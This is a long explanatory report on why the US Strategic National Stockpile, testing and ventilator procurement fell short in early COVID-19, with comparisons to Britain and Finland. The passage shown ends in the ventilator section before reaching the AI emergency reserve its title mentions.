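# Stockpile, testing and surge manufacturing failures in COVID-19, and what a reserve for AI emergencies would hold

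## What did the United States have ready for a pandemic in January 2020?

COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan, China, in late 2019, reached the United States in January 2020 and had killed more than 100,000 people there by the end of May. American hospitals ran short of masks and tests, and planned how to choose which patients would get a ventilator if those ran short too. The federal government had kept a medical reserve for two decades and had a law that let it put its own orders ahead of other customers', but neither met the need in time. Governments now also have to decide what to keep ready for AI emergencies, without knowing when one will come or what kind it will be. The pandemic is a useful case because auditors have documented in some detail what the reserve held, who ran it and when it ran out.

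### The Strategic National Stockpile

The Strategic National Stockpile ("the Stockpile" from here on) is the federal store of drugs, vaccines, devices and supplies for health emergencies. Congress founded it in a spending law of October 1998, under the name National Pharmaceutical Stockpile, and gave it to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, to run. The original worry was an attack. According to ASPR's *Stockpile Responses*, a short history from the office that runs the reserve today, the plan was to gather large quantities of medical supplies against agents such as anthrax, smallpox and botulism, and to get them to any community within 12 hours of a federal decision. (An Associated Press report in Fortune (2020) gives a different origin: fear of supply disruptions from the Y2K computer bug.)

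The Stockpile's present mission dates from 2002, when Congress, after the September 11 and anthrax attacks, renamed the reserve and directed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to maintain it for "a bioterrorist attack or other public health emergency". That wording covers almost any health emergency, and the Stockpile's work expanded accordingly. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, lists the additions: antiviral drugs for influenza in 2003, portable hospital units in 2004, hurricane relief in 2005, and protective equipment for the Ebola response in 2014. Smallpox and anthrax still accounted for about three-quarters of the money HHS committed to non-COVID supplies between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, according to *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Gottron and Wyatt, 2023), a Congressional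 Research Service report.

The Stockpile supplements and resupplies state and local inventories once an emergency has drained them. A state that expects to run out works with a regional federal coordinator to find the best source. If that is the Stockpile, the coordinator helps the state send a request to the HHS operations centre. Federal officials then decide whether to fill the request in full, in part or not at all. The state must have its own plan for receiving, storing and distributing whatever arrives, and it bears the cost while it holds the goods.

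Most of the goods are in federal warehouses at undisclosed locations. Less than 5 percent are in "push packages", containers of mixed supplies that planners aim to deliver anywhere in the country within 12 hours. Antidotes to nerve agents, which victims need within minutes, are in more than 1,340 local caches. The government previously also paid vendors to hold goods for it and rotate them through their ordinary sales to keep the stock fresh. Gottron and Wyatt note that HHS ended all of those contracts in 2017 and resumed the practice only during the pandemic.

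This arrangement works well when an emergency hits one place, or when everyone needs something the warehouses hold in bulk. On September 11, 2001, supplies reached New York City within seven hours. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the Stockpile shipped antiviral drugs to 62 areas in a week. But in March 2020, every state wanted the same few items at once. Between 11 and 24 March, the Stockpile sent out about 90 percent of its pandemic-related stock in three shipments, including some 12 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter at least 95 percent of airborne particles), 30 million other masks and 5 million surgical gowns. After that it had little left to send. The HHS Office of Inspector General judged the distribution effective and attributed the shortfall to factors outside the Stockpile's control. That judgment is fair to the warehouse staff, but the auditors did not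 review how the officials above them made decisions.

HHS had also moved the reserve, on 1 October 2018, from the CDC to its preparedness office, now the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). Greg Burel, a former director of the Stockpile, wrote that the move was meant to align it better with other federal work on emergency medicines and equipment. When the auditors asked for the plan for merging the two organisations, ASPR staff said they had never seen one. When the pandemic came, Stockpile employees were still switching between CDC and ASPR computer systems, and they had to break off from the response to explain to ASPR colleagues how the Stockpile allocates supplies. The HHS Office of Inspector General did not close its recommendation on finishing the merger until July 2024.

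### Who does what in a health emergency

HHS leads the federal response to a health emergency, and three of the four agencies that matter most here belong to it. The CDC tracks disease, advises doctors and the public, and in 2020 designed the country's first coronavirus test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs, medical devices and tests. In a declared emergency, it can grant an emergency use authorization, which is permission to use a product it has not approved. ASPR coordinates the medical response and runs the Stockpile. The fourth agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), is part of the Department of Homeland Security and deals mainly with hurricanes, floods and fires. It moves supplies, coordinates other agencies and pays disaster relief.

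State and local governments carry out much of the work, partly with federal money. In fiscal year 2024 the CDC awarded $654 million for public health departments and ASPR awarded $240 million for hospitals and other health care providers. *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the two agencies still had no formal mechanism for coordinating these programmes, which they had managed jointly from 2012 to 2018.

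Existing plans, including a version that FEMA and HHS finished in March 2020, gave HHS the lead in a pandemic. On 19 March the White House put FEMA in charge instead. According to *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, 2022), this was the first known time the agency had led the response to a public health incident. The switch broke up channels that ASPR and the states had set up before the pandemic, which generally ran through state public health agencies. Only two weeks earlier, ASPR's coordinators had sent states instructions for requesting protective equipment from the Stockpile. Some states now had to give the same information to both agencies, and some shipments reached state warehouses when nobody was there to receive them.

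### Three ways to meet a sudden need

Surge capacity is the ability to raise output, staff or service well above normal within days or weeks. A government can get it from a stockpile of goods bought in advance, or from standby capacity, which means factories, computers or people it pays to be ready but does not fully use in normal times. It can also make emergency purchases once the crisis has begun, at whatever prices and delays it then faces.

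Stockpiled goods arrive fastest, but they expire and help only if planners anticipated the right emergency. Standby manufacturing capacity takes longer to deliver and costs money every year, but it can keep producing after a stockpile runs out. Emergency purchasing costs nothing in advance, but buyers must then compete with everyone else for supplies. In March 2020 the federal government announced an order for 500 million masks; the House Oversight Committee (2020) warned that suppliers might take up to 18 months to fill it. Goods bought overseas also have to be transported. Between 29 March and 30 June, FEMA spent $237.6 million on flights that brought in about 1.1 billion gloves, masks, gowns and other items for private distributors. Homeland Security Today, summarising a later audit, reports that the goods did not always go where the need was greatest.

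In January 2020, the United States was relying mostly on emergency purchases for personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks, gowns, gloves and face shields. In August 2019, federal agencies and states had rehearsed an influenza pandemic in a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion. They found that the world's factories could not meet American demand for PPE, that other countries would keep their output for their own citizens, and that the United States produced too little domestically to restock. ASPR issued its report on the exercise in January 2020, the same month as the first American COVID-19 cases.

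Hospitals had little slack because most of them practised just-in-time inventory, holding only enough stock to last until the next delivery. In ordinary years this saves storage and ties up less money, and manufacturers do the same with their raw materials. But it depends on steady use and steady deliveries, and in March 2020 both changed at once. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Experiences Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a telephone survey of 323 hospitals between 23 and 27 March, describes one medical centre whose mask use had risen from about 200 a day to 2,000, so that a month's supply at the old rate would last three days. Another hospital's purchaser reported delays of three to six months for masks and other key supplies.

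### January to May 2020

The dates below come mainly from the CDC's museum timeline and Brookings' *The federal government’s coronavirus response*, a record of official actions up to late March 2020. The right-hand column shows when each shortage became national.

| Date | Event | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Scientists in China and Australia publish the genome of the virus, which laboratories need in order to design a test | |
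| 20 January | The CDC reports the first confirmed US case, in Washington State | |
| 31 January | The health secretary declares a public health emergency | |
| 4 February | The FDA authorises the CDC's test; shipping starts the next day | |
| 8–12 February | A New York laboratory reports untrustworthy results, and the CDC then discloses that its kits are flawed | Tests |
| 25 February | The health secretary tells the Senate that the Stockpile has too few masks | Masks |
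| 29 February | The FDA lets laboratories use their own validated tests before it has reviewed them | |
| 11 March | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic; the Stockpile begins its three mass shipments | |
| 13 March | The president declares a national emergency | |
| 18–19 March | The president invokes the Defense Production Act, the emergency production law; FEMA takes over the response | |
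| 27 March | The president uses the Act to direct General Motors to make ventilators; confirmed cases pass 100,000 | |
| 1 April | Two members of Congress write to the health secretary about a nationwide lack of ventilators | Ventilators |
| 8 April | HHS announces the first ventilator contract under the Act, with General Motors | |
| 20 April | Shortages of protective equipment become dire, above all in New York | |
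| 28 May | Recorded US deaths pass 100,000 | |

Tests ran short first, but few people could see the shortage because so little testing kept the count of known cases low. Officials took the low count as a sign that testing was adequate. On 26 February the CDC was still telling state and local officials that capacity was more than sufficient. A month later, hospitals in the inspector general's survey were often waiting seven days or longer for results, and one hospital would normally have considered 24 hours slow.

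The government admitted a mask shortage on 25 February, when Alex Azar, the health secretary, told senators that health workers would need at least 300 million. MedTech Dive reported that the Stockpile held 30 million N95 respirators. National Geographic instead reported 30 million surgical masks and only 12 million respirators, which fits what the Stockpile later shipped. By mid-March, doctors and nurses were warning on social media that masks and gowns were running low, according to an Associated Press report on the PBS website.

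The ventilator date is the least certain of the three. In their letter of 1 April, DeLauro and Murray (2020) described a "nationwide shortage", but they were pressing the administration to act and had reason to put the case strongly. In the last week of March, no hospital in the inspector general's survey reported limiting ventilator use. Hospitals were renting machines, converting anaesthesia equipment and considering whom they would treat first if the surge came. The evidence to the end of March therefore suggests that hospitals expected a shortage, and states had begun circulating rationing rules for it. The CDC's timeline records critical ventilator shortages in New York by 10 April.

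### Three kinds of failure

It is easy to run these events together as one story of a country caught unprepared, but they went wrong in different ways and call for different remedies. With masks, the government held too little of a simple product that worked perfectly well. More money and more warehouse space, spent in time, would have helped. With the test, the CDC had a product within weeks of the genome's publication, and many laboratories could not get it to work. A larger store of the same kits would have been a larger store of faulty kits; what the country lacked was a check that caught the fault before shipping, or a second test to fall back on. With ventilators, the government had an emergency law and a capable manufacturer, but its first contract under that law came almost three months after the genome. Here the trouble was timing, since a factory that starts in April cannot supply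 a hospital in March. (The ventilator reserve was also too small, so the categories overlap.)

The testing shortage also caused part of the mask shortage. While they waited for results, hospitals had to treat every patient with symptoms as infected, and staff wore protective equipment for each visit. One hospital was using 307 masks a day on 23 suspected cases, or about 13 for each patient. An administrator at another hospital complained that when such a patient tested negative, staff had used the equipment for nothing. A bigger stock of masks would have made up for the lack of tests only until the masks ran out.

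## Why was there so little protective equipment in the stockpile?

The Stockpile once held far more masks than it sent out in March 2020. In 2006 the federal government bought 104 million N95 respirators for it, in case of an influenza pandemic. In 2009 the government gave most of them to the states to fight H1N1 swine flu, and it never bought enough to replace them.

### Counting the respirators

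The figure of 104 million comes from *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain*, a 2017 article by Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues, including Greg Burel, then the Stockpile's director. The same purchase included 52 million facemasks, the looser kind that hospitals put on sick patients. Planners meant the purchase as a start on closing a much larger gap.

When H1N1 arrived in April 2009, orders for respirators exceeded supply by so much that the backlog reached two to three years. The Stockpile released 75 percent of its respirators and 25 percent of its facemasks, about 100 million items in total according to Patel and colleagues. Other accounts give 85 million, which excludes the facemasks. In late 2019, two Stockpile officials wrote in Domestic Preparedness that the release was 85.1 million N95 respirators and 19.6 million other pieces of protective equipment. The sources differ slightly,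 since 75 percent of the Stockpile's 104 million respirators is 78 million. By the officials' figure, about 19 million respirators remained.

In early March 2020 even the people in charge were unsure how many masks the Stockpile had left. Robert Kadlec, the head of ASPR, told a Senate committee that it had 35 million N95s, and health officials then corrected the figure to about a third of that. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* reports an HHS count of 12 million respirators, plus another 5 million that had expired. *Mask Confusion*, by the government watchdog POGO, instead includes the 5 million expired respirators in a total of 12 to 13 million, which would mean that only 7 or 8 million were unexpired.

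The March shipments do not settle the matter. The Stockpile sent out about 12 million respirators and kept a tenth of its protective equipment for federal responders, according to *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty* (Biesecker, 2020). That suggests a total of about 13 million, which fits POGO's count if the shipments included expired respirators.

Reporters compared this stock with a national need of 3.5 billion respirators, the figure in The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day*. That estimate predates COVID-19 and is for a severe influenza pandemic. *Mask or no mask for COVID-19* gives the scenarios behind it, which Carias and colleagues calculated for an outbreak infecting 20 to 30 percent of the population. The 3.5 billion figure is the upper end of the base case, the lowest scenario, which starts at 1.7 billion. The middle scenario runs from 2.6 to 4.3 billion,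 and the highest reaches 7.3 billion.

| Date | N95 respirators | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 104 million | Bought with pandemic influenza funds |
| 2009–10 | 85.1 million | Released for H1N1; the figure of "about 100 million" includes facemasks |
| Early 2020 | 12–13 million | In stock; sources disagree on whether this includes 5 million expired |
| 11–24 March 2020 | 12 million | Sent to states and other jurisdictions |
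| Severe influenza pandemic | 1.7–3.5 billion | Estimated need, base case |

Thirteen million is less than 1 percent of even the lowest estimate, but the entire 2006 purchase would have covered only 3 to 6 percent of the base case. Even if HHS had replaced every respirator it gave away in 2009, hospitals would probably still have run short in 2020, though later.

### How HHS decided what to buy

An interagency committee with an unwieldy name, the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, advised HHS on what the Stockpile should hold and in what quantity. In its October 2023 audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the committee considered whether a product was on sale commercially, and that the Stockpile gave priority to those that were not. Hospitals buy masks all the time, and they have no reason to buy smallpox vaccine. Masks therefore ranked low. The committee's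 plan for 2017 and 2018 listed contracts for anthrax, smallpox, influenza, and chemical and radiological threats, along with general supplies such as sutures, syringes and gloves. It listed no contracts for masks or gowns. (The auditors also write that the Stockpile had not held protective equipment in large quantities before the Ebola outbreak of 2014, which is hard to square with the 104 million respirators of 2006.)

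The auditors also blame plans that centred on deliberate attacks and influenza. That explains the lack of tests better than the lack of masks. Federal exercises assumed that doctors would recognise influenza patients by their symptoms, so nobody planned for mass testing, and the coronavirus then spread through people who had no symptoms. But health workers need masks in an influenza pandemic too, so even a committee preparing only for influenza had good reason to restock. Influenza was the reason for the 2006 purchase and the basis of the 3.5 billion estimate.

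The law requires HHS to review the Stockpile's contents every year. The last review before the pandemic covered the 2016 inventory. ASPR began reorganising in mid-2017, the review committee did not meet from 2018 to 2020, and the Stockpile kept buying from the old lists. The auditors conclude that without a current review, the Stockpile could not accurately identify what it needed. The lapse may matter less than this suggests, because the committee completed a review every year from 2006 to 2016 and the Stockpile still did not replace its respirators in the years after H1N1.

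The Press Democrat reports that in mid-2009 the manufacturers' trade group urged "immediate action" to restock N95s. The manufacturers stood to profit, but the association of state health officials made the same recommendation in a federally funded report in 2010.

Lack of money was the more persistent obstacle. The Stockpile received about $51 million a year from 1998 to 2001. Its budget was much larger after the attacks of 2001, usually about $600 million a year according to The Press Democrat. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes the budget as relatively flat from 2002 onwards, with a slight rise from 2008 to 2010 and an overall decline from then until 2017. While the CDC ran the Stockpile, officials said they could not ask for more without cutting other CDC programmes. The budget began to rise slightly after the Stockpile moved to ASPR in 2018, but ASPR's request for 2019 would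 have replaced expiring goods without closing all the gaps that planners had identified.

Much of the Stockpile's annual budget was committed before masks were discussed. The money went first to staff, utilities and security, then to maintaining existing goods and buying what the law or the committee called for. A separate HHS agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, pays for the first purchase of new drugs and vaccines against attacks, but the Stockpile must store them and replace them when they expire. Each successful new drug therefore added to the Stockpile's running costs.

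Protective equipment, by contrast, was usually bought with one-off emergency money, as in 2006 and during the Ebola outbreak. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, told Congress in May 2020 that such money was only a temporary fix and that the regular budget had to grow. ASPR agreed with the auditors that funding had fallen behind, and objected only to their calling this an "internal" factor, because Congress sets the amount.

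### Two weeks in March

The Stockpile adapted its influenza plan, which sends goods to every jurisdiction according to population. The plan calls for three shipments over 28 days, but in 2020 the Stockpile completed them in two weeks, leaving about a tenth of the relevant stock in its warehouses. Besides the masks and gowns, the shipments contained 6 million face shields, 22,000 coveralls and 16 million pairs of gloves.

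This is why the HHS Office of Inspector General could call the Stockpile operationally effective in a report whose title says it was not positioned to respond effectively. The auditors judged operations effective because staff followed established procedures and delivered the supplies. They faulted the strategy because the Stockpile did not hold what the country would need. A small inventory makes the operational standard fairly easy to meet, since there is little to deliver.

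By the middle of March the Stockpile had requests for millions of items it could not supply. Few of those asking had much of their own. California had been an exception. It bought 50 million N95s some years before H1N1, nearly half as many as the federal government, and in 2009 decided to hand out up to half of them, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CDPH Delivering Millions of N95 Respirators* (2009). The federal auditors found that by 2020 the states did not maintain their own stockpiles. Some hospitals had also built up stocks around 2009. Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables* reports that those masks were expiring and that rebuilding the stocks would cost many millions of dollars.

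Hospitals running on just-in-time deliveries therefore turned to their distributors, then to their states, and the states turned to the Stockpile, all within a few weeks. The Stockpile had bought few masks because hospitals could get them on the market, and hospitals had kept few because the market normally delivered on time. When deliveries stopped, the hospitals' last resort was a federal reserve stocked on the assumption that they could buy their own masks.

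Once the reserve was empty, cities, hospitals, states and the federal government were all trying to buy equipment at the same time. The US Conference of Mayors surveyed 213 mayors in March and found that most cities did not have enough equipment and could not obtain it. Hospitals bought protective equipment from paint shops, car repair suppliers and beauty salons. The National Governors Association wrote in April that states were competing with one another and with the federal government. HHS also ordered late. Biesecker found that it placed its first bulk order for N95s on 12 March, with large deliveries not due until the end of April.

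The shortage also changed what counted as usable equipment. On 10 March the CDC said that ordinary facemasks were acceptable when respirators ran out. On 18 March, *US struggles to fill requests for protective gear* (Selsky, 2020) reported that some of the goods that reached states were out of date, and that at least two states had received far less than they had asked for. The government had some evidence on whether old respirators still worked, because its workplace safety institute, NIOSH, had examined N95s from ten storage sites with different conditions and published a report on 25 March. Two weeks later, AIHA's *NIOSH Study of Stockpiled Respirators May Inform Decisions to Release Expired N95s* (2020) reported that officials were still considering whether to release expired respirators from some stockpiles.

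### Was it right to buy drugs first?

Burel defended the choice before the Senate in June 2020. He said that, without more money, the committee had recommended against buying products that are generally available commercially, such as protective equipment, so that the Stockpile could concentrate on things it could not get quickly in an emergency. The Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent* reports other former managers as saying that the Stockpile was not designed to supply the whole country with protective equipment for months.

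There are good arguments for this. The Stockpile is the only source of several licensed products, so a city attacked with smallpox would get no vaccine if the Stockpile held none. A hospital without federal masks can at least try other sellers, reuse the masks it has or switch to a less protective type. Since even 104 million respirators would have met only a few percent of the estimated need, an official with $600 million a year could reasonably doubt that masks were the best use of the money.

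The argument assumes that a product on sale in normal times will still be on sale in a pandemic. Officials had twice seen that assumption fail. During H1N1, distributors filled only part of each order, so hospitals placed the same order with several vendors, and manufacturers could not tell how much of the demand was real. After the CDC issued new advice on Ebola equipment in October 2014, orders rose to between 10 and 200 times normal within two weeks, although the United States had only a handful of patients. Patel and colleagues described both episodes in 2017 and warned that American suppliers had "minimal ability to rapidly surge production" and that foreign governments might keep their factories' output at home.

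Burel, one of those co-authors, judged products by whether the Stockpile could get them quickly in an emergency. By that test, N95 respirators belonged on the list with the vaccines. The budget could justify holding far fewer than the country would need, but it less clearly justified a plan with no mask contracts, especially when reusable respirators could have protected more staff with fewer items. The Veterans Administration had bought 180,000 reusable respirators for its health workers, Relias Media reports.

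Leaving masks to the market also required telling hospitals and states plainly that they would have to stockpile their own. Instead, the auditors found "an unrealistic view of the Stockpile's capabilities". A state that expects federal masks has less reason to pay for its own, so the misunderstanding probably made the shortage worse.

### Britain and Finland

The United Kingdom's experience suggests that a larger budget and an explicit target for masks might not have been enough. The country had a pandemic stock with target volumes for each item. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the British public inquiry's volume on procurement, explains that planners sized the stock for a 15-week wave of influenza and intended it only for hospitals treating patients with symptoms. Care homes and family doctors were to buy their own protective equipment.

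Most protective equipment has a shelf life of 60 months, and British officials had let much of theirs expire. Of 3.8 million masks in England in January 2020, they expected only 1.3 million to be usable by April. Wales had no in-date respirators of the standard its hospitals needed. In October 2019 England had less than a quarter of its target volumes of aprons and gloves. Committees acted slowly on gowns. In June 2019 expert advisers recommended buying 20 million, the board overseeing the stock discussed the idea in October, and purchasing began in February 2020. Until then there were no gowns in the stockpile, apart from a small number in Northern Ireland.

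Britain, unlike the United States, also had contracts that committed suppliers to deliver during a pandemic. Officials considered this cheaper than a bigger stock and checked every six months that the suppliers could deliver. They activated the contracts on 31 January 2020. Worldwide demand then soared, governments restricted exports and freight broke down, so the suppliers could not deliver. Nobody had prepared a backup plan. The UK's four governments then spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment, and Hallett concludes that they wasted almost £10 billion of it.

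The stockpiles of England, Wales and Northern Ireland were still short in December 2024, June 2025 and September 2025, and in 2025 an order for gloves was taking a year to arrive. Hallett recommends at least three months' supply for the whole health and care system, almost no tolerance for expired goods, and published inspections every year.

Finland had the better reputation. Its National Emergency Supply Agency has kept reserves of fuel, food and other essentials for decades, and the national pandemic plan also told health and care providers to hold three to six months of protective equipment. According to the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Finland ökar sin materialberedskap*, the state reserve had plenty of respirators when the epidemic began, which gave the government time to buy more. The agency began distributing them on 23 March 2020 through five university hospital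 districts, in proportion to population, according to the ministry's *The Finnish State will ensure the sufficiency of protective equipment* (2020).

But the providers' three to six months of supplies assumed normal use. At the tenfold increase that one American medical centre reported, a three-month supply lasts nine days. Some of Finland's masks were also old. A written question in the Finnish Parliament (2020) cites an agency director's statement that some dated from the 2009 influenza pandemic; some had expired in 2012, and users found the elastic crumbling. The government replied that the agency had stored them as the manufacturers instructed and that the elastic was replaceable. The state's technical research centre had also tested expired stock in February, before its release. MTV Uutiset's *Näin pääministeri Marin kommentoi taas herännyttä maskikohua* reports that by the day the stockpile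 was opened, it was clear that it would not last long. Finland then bought on the same market as everyone else, and two million surgical masks from China proved unfit for hospital use, according to Business Recorder's *Finland discovers masks bought from China not hospital-safe*.

The National Audit Office of Finland concluded that the country had mostly secured its supplies during the pandemic, and that its worst problems were with protective equipment for health care in the early stages. Finland had an advantage over the United States, though a smaller one than its reputation suggests. It still had its masks from 2009, which gave it some time.

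Finland pays for its reserves from a dedicated fund, fed by a stockpile fee, which ought to protect them from the yearly competition for money that the American Stockpile faced. But the National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) reports that the fee no longer covers the cost of stockpiling. Its yearly revenue, after inflation, has almost halved since the early 2000s. Most of the fund's €2.1 billion balance sheet is the stockpiled goods, with little cash to replace them. Some of the money has also gone to other agencies' everyday expenses, including salaries at the national cyber security centre.

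## Why did the ventilator reserve fall short, and then overshoot?

The Stockpile distributed most of its masks in two weeks, but it never ran out of ventilators. It had about 19,000 when the pandemic began and more than 95,000 in its warehouses by August 2020. But the original reserve was far too small for the epidemic that forecasters expected in March. Two attempts to enlarge it cheaply had failed, so HHS rushed to order about 198,000 machines. Most of those it received arrived after the first peak, when doctors were using ventilators on fewer patients.

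### What a ventilator needs

A ventilator pushes air with extra oxygen into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough alone. In severe COVID-19, fluid fills the tiny air sacs where oxygen passes into the blood. The ventilator's pressure can stop these sacs from collapsing. Doctors intubate the sickest patients, passing a tube down the windpipe. These patients usually need sedatives to tolerate the tube, and trained staff must watch them and adjust the machine day and night.

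A ventilator is useless without specialised staff to run it, and unskilled use can injure the lungs. *How to Surge to Face the SARS-CoV-2 Outbreak*, advice drawn from the early epidemic in northern Italy, predicted that specialised staff would be one of the biggest bottlenecks. In *Canadian critical care nurses experiences on the front lines*, nurses describe shortages of oxygen and protective equipment, but one found the lack of people harder to manage than the lack of materials. Equipment also needs maintenance and spare parts, and *Optimizing respiratory management in resource-limited settings* lists common problems in poorer hospitals, including machines sold without a maintenance contract, flow meters that break with no spares, and disposable tubing that staff have to reuse.

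### How many worked in March 2020?

The fullest count, which an HHS spokesperson gave to FactCheck.org, appears in *Trump Inherited More Ventilators Than Have Been Distributed* (2020). In March 2020, the Stockpile had 16,660 ventilators ready for use and another 2,425 in maintenance. The total had been about 19,000 for many years.

HHS called that maintenance routine, but the New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) attributes the problem to a lapse in maintenance contracts. The manufacturer Vyaire's contract to service some of the machines expired in late August 2019. HHS gave a broader contract to another company, Agiliti, but Vyaire protested, and Agiliti received a stop-work order before it had begun. Agiliti did not get the $38 million job until late January 2020. On 1 April, 2,109 ventilators were still unavailable, and HHS had sped up the contract to have them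 ready by the end of the month.

The two accounts agree fairly well on the numbers but differ on the cause. According to ASPR's *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance*, some machines are always out of service because the Stockpile has each one serviced every year, twice as often as the manufacturer recommends. But a five-month halt in servicing probably made the backlog worse. At worst, the halt made about an eighth of the country's reserve unavailable in the first weeks. Some of the machines that were shipped also had faults. California reported that 170 arrived broken, while FEMA said that the problems were limited to external batteries.

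Despite the lapse, the reserve still had thousands of working machines, which federal officials were holding back until they knew where the virus would hit next. Illinois asked for 4,000 and got 450. Virginia asked for 350 and had received none by 1 April. A FEMA official told states not to expect ventilators unless patients were at risk of dying within 72 hours without them. HHS said in June that the Stockpile had met every request, which can only be true if HHS didn't count requests that officials had cut or states had dropped.

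### Two attempts at a cheap ventilator

Planners had known for years that 19,000 ventilators was too few. HHS's Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) estimated that a moderate influenza pandemic would require 70,000 more, according to a New York Times passage quoted in *Project Aura*, an online forum thread. Hospital ventilators were expensive, and experts expected a shortage of technicians trained to run them.

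In 2008 BARDA asked companies for a portable ventilator that would ideally cost less than $2,000 and that inexperienced staff could operate. Bidders had to show that they could make 10,000 in six months and promise to honour government contracts during a pandemic. Few companies bid, according to ProPublica's *Taxpayers Paid Millions to Design a Low-Cost Ventilator for a Pandemic*. In September 2010 BARDA signed a $6.4 million contract with Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian company. Constantine Cannon's *The Missing Ventilator Stockpile Was Not Inevitable* puts the target price by then at $3,000, less than a third of the usual commercial price.

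Covidien, a much larger device maker, bought Newport for $108 million in May 2012. It moved staff off the project. The lead designer was told to finish with nobody working for him, and he left for another job. Covidien also asked for more money, and BARDA added almost $2 million. In 2014, after Covidien asked to be released from the contract, the government cancelled it without having received any ventilators.

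Medtronic, which bought Covidien in 2015, disputes that the takeover killed a sound project. *Medtronic responds to NY Times story about failed ventilator contract* (Whooley, 2020) reports the company's position that Newport had promised more than it could deliver, and that the machine could not be built near the target cost and lacked the required clearance for newborns. Medtronic has an obvious interest in this version, but the next company also struggled, which suggests that the design was hard as well as neglected.

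That company, Philips, agreed in September 2014 to develop a ventilator for $13.8 million, and HHS got an option to buy 10,000 at $3,280 each once the FDA had cleared the design. All 10,000 were originally due in the Stockpile by June 2019. HHS extended the development deadline four times, once under President Obama and three times under President Trump. The FDA cleared the machine in July 2019 and HHS ordered the 10,000 in September, but none had arrived when the pandemic began.

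*The Trump Administration’s Failures in Contract Management and Inept Negotiation* (2020), a staff report from the Democratic-led House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy, concludes too confidently that the country would have had all 10,000 ventilators in time if the administration had held Philips to its contract. Refusing an extension would not have finished the design. Even after the FDA cleared it, the contract allowed nine months for the first 2,500 machines, so an order placed on the day of clearance would have brought them in mid-April 2020 and the last ones a year later.

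The subcommittee's criticism of how the contract was handled in early 2020 is stronger, because it rests on emails. Philips offered on 21 January to speed up deliveries, but HHS did not take up the offer until 4 March. Philips then proposed a change to the contract that it said would help, and HHS agreed before asking how much time it would save. Philips could not promise that it would save any. The amendment, signed on 11 March, removed every interim deadline and left all 10,000 machines due in September 2022. Philips delivered the first 200 in June 2020.

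Meanwhile, Philips was selling commercial versions of the same ventilator around the world. Its American plants were making 1,000 ventilators of all types a week by early 2020. A company spokesman told ProPublica that the stockpile version had never been mass-produced and would need slow trial runs. HHS had helped pay for the design but had not secured first claim on the production line.

### The orders of April 2020

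In April HHS turned to priority-rated orders, which suppliers must fill before other customers' orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives the totals for that month's orders to General Motors, Philips, General Electric, Hill-Rom, Medtronic, ResMed and Vyaire. Medtech Insight's *GE Scoops Up Second US Govt Contract This Week To Make Ventilators* reports a separate order for a simpler machine that General Electric and Ford built together.

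| Order | Ventilators | Total | Price per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips, September 2019 | 10,000 | $32.8 million | $3,280 |
| General Motors, April 2020 | 30,000 | $489.4 million | $16,313 |
| Philips, April 2020 | 43,000 | $646.7 million | $15,040 |
| Five other makers, April 2020 | 31,416 | $533.2 million | $16,972 |
| General Electric with Ford, April 2020 | 50,000 | $336 million | $6,720 |

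The first three April orders cost roughly five times as much per machine as the 2019 order. The 2019 price excludes development, which HHS had also paid for and which had grown to $14.4 million. Spreading that sum over 10,000 machines raises the price to about $4,700 each, still less than a third of what HHS paid in April.

The subcommittee found that the Philips model HHS bought in April was functionally identical to the $3,280 one. White House officials led by Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, accepted Philips's first offer without trying to lower it. Ninety-two other American buyers ordered the same model. None paid more than HHS, and some small buyers paid as little as $9,327. The subcommittee put the possible waste at up to $504 million, the price difference of $11,720 multiplied by 43,000 ventilators.

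Philips (2020) replied the same day that it had never raised prices to profit from the crisis. It said the package HHS chose, with a stand and accessories, had a list price of over $21,000, so $15,000 was a discount even though it included part of the cost of faster delivery. It added that the 2014 deal was chiefly a research contract with a one-time option at a price far below commercial levels. Two Republican congressmen, quoted by Fox News, accused the Democrats of politicising the pandemic and defended the speed of the purchase.

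Philips has a point about the $3,280 price, which it had offered once, for a fixed number of machines, in return for development money. But a list price is weak evidence when other customers were paying much less. Some paid $9,327, which would put the excess on 43,000 machines at about $244 million, or less if those buyers went without the accessories. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements* examined the five largest ventilator contracts and found the monitoring too poor for ASPR to determine whether the spending was reasonable.

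### Why the machines came late and stayed in storage

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a forecasting group at the University of Washington, expected a peak in mid-April with 32,000 ventilators needed. HHS announced seven ventilator contracts on 13 April, five days after its first. The American Hospital Association's *HHS to increase Strategic National Stockpile's ventilator count* gives the delivery schedule as 6,190 machines by 8 May, 29,510 more by 1 June, and 137,431 by the end of the year. Even if every company met that schedule, less than 5 percent of the machines would arrive in the first month.

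A hospital ventilator has about 650 parts, and Philips depended on more than 100 smaller companies for them. Philips still raised its output to 4,000 a week by July, eight times its pre-pandemic level. Ford and General Electric had promised 50,000 by mid-July and made fewer than half, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Press Herald. Nobody had made their model on that scale before, and they had to find new suppliers for about a third of the parts.

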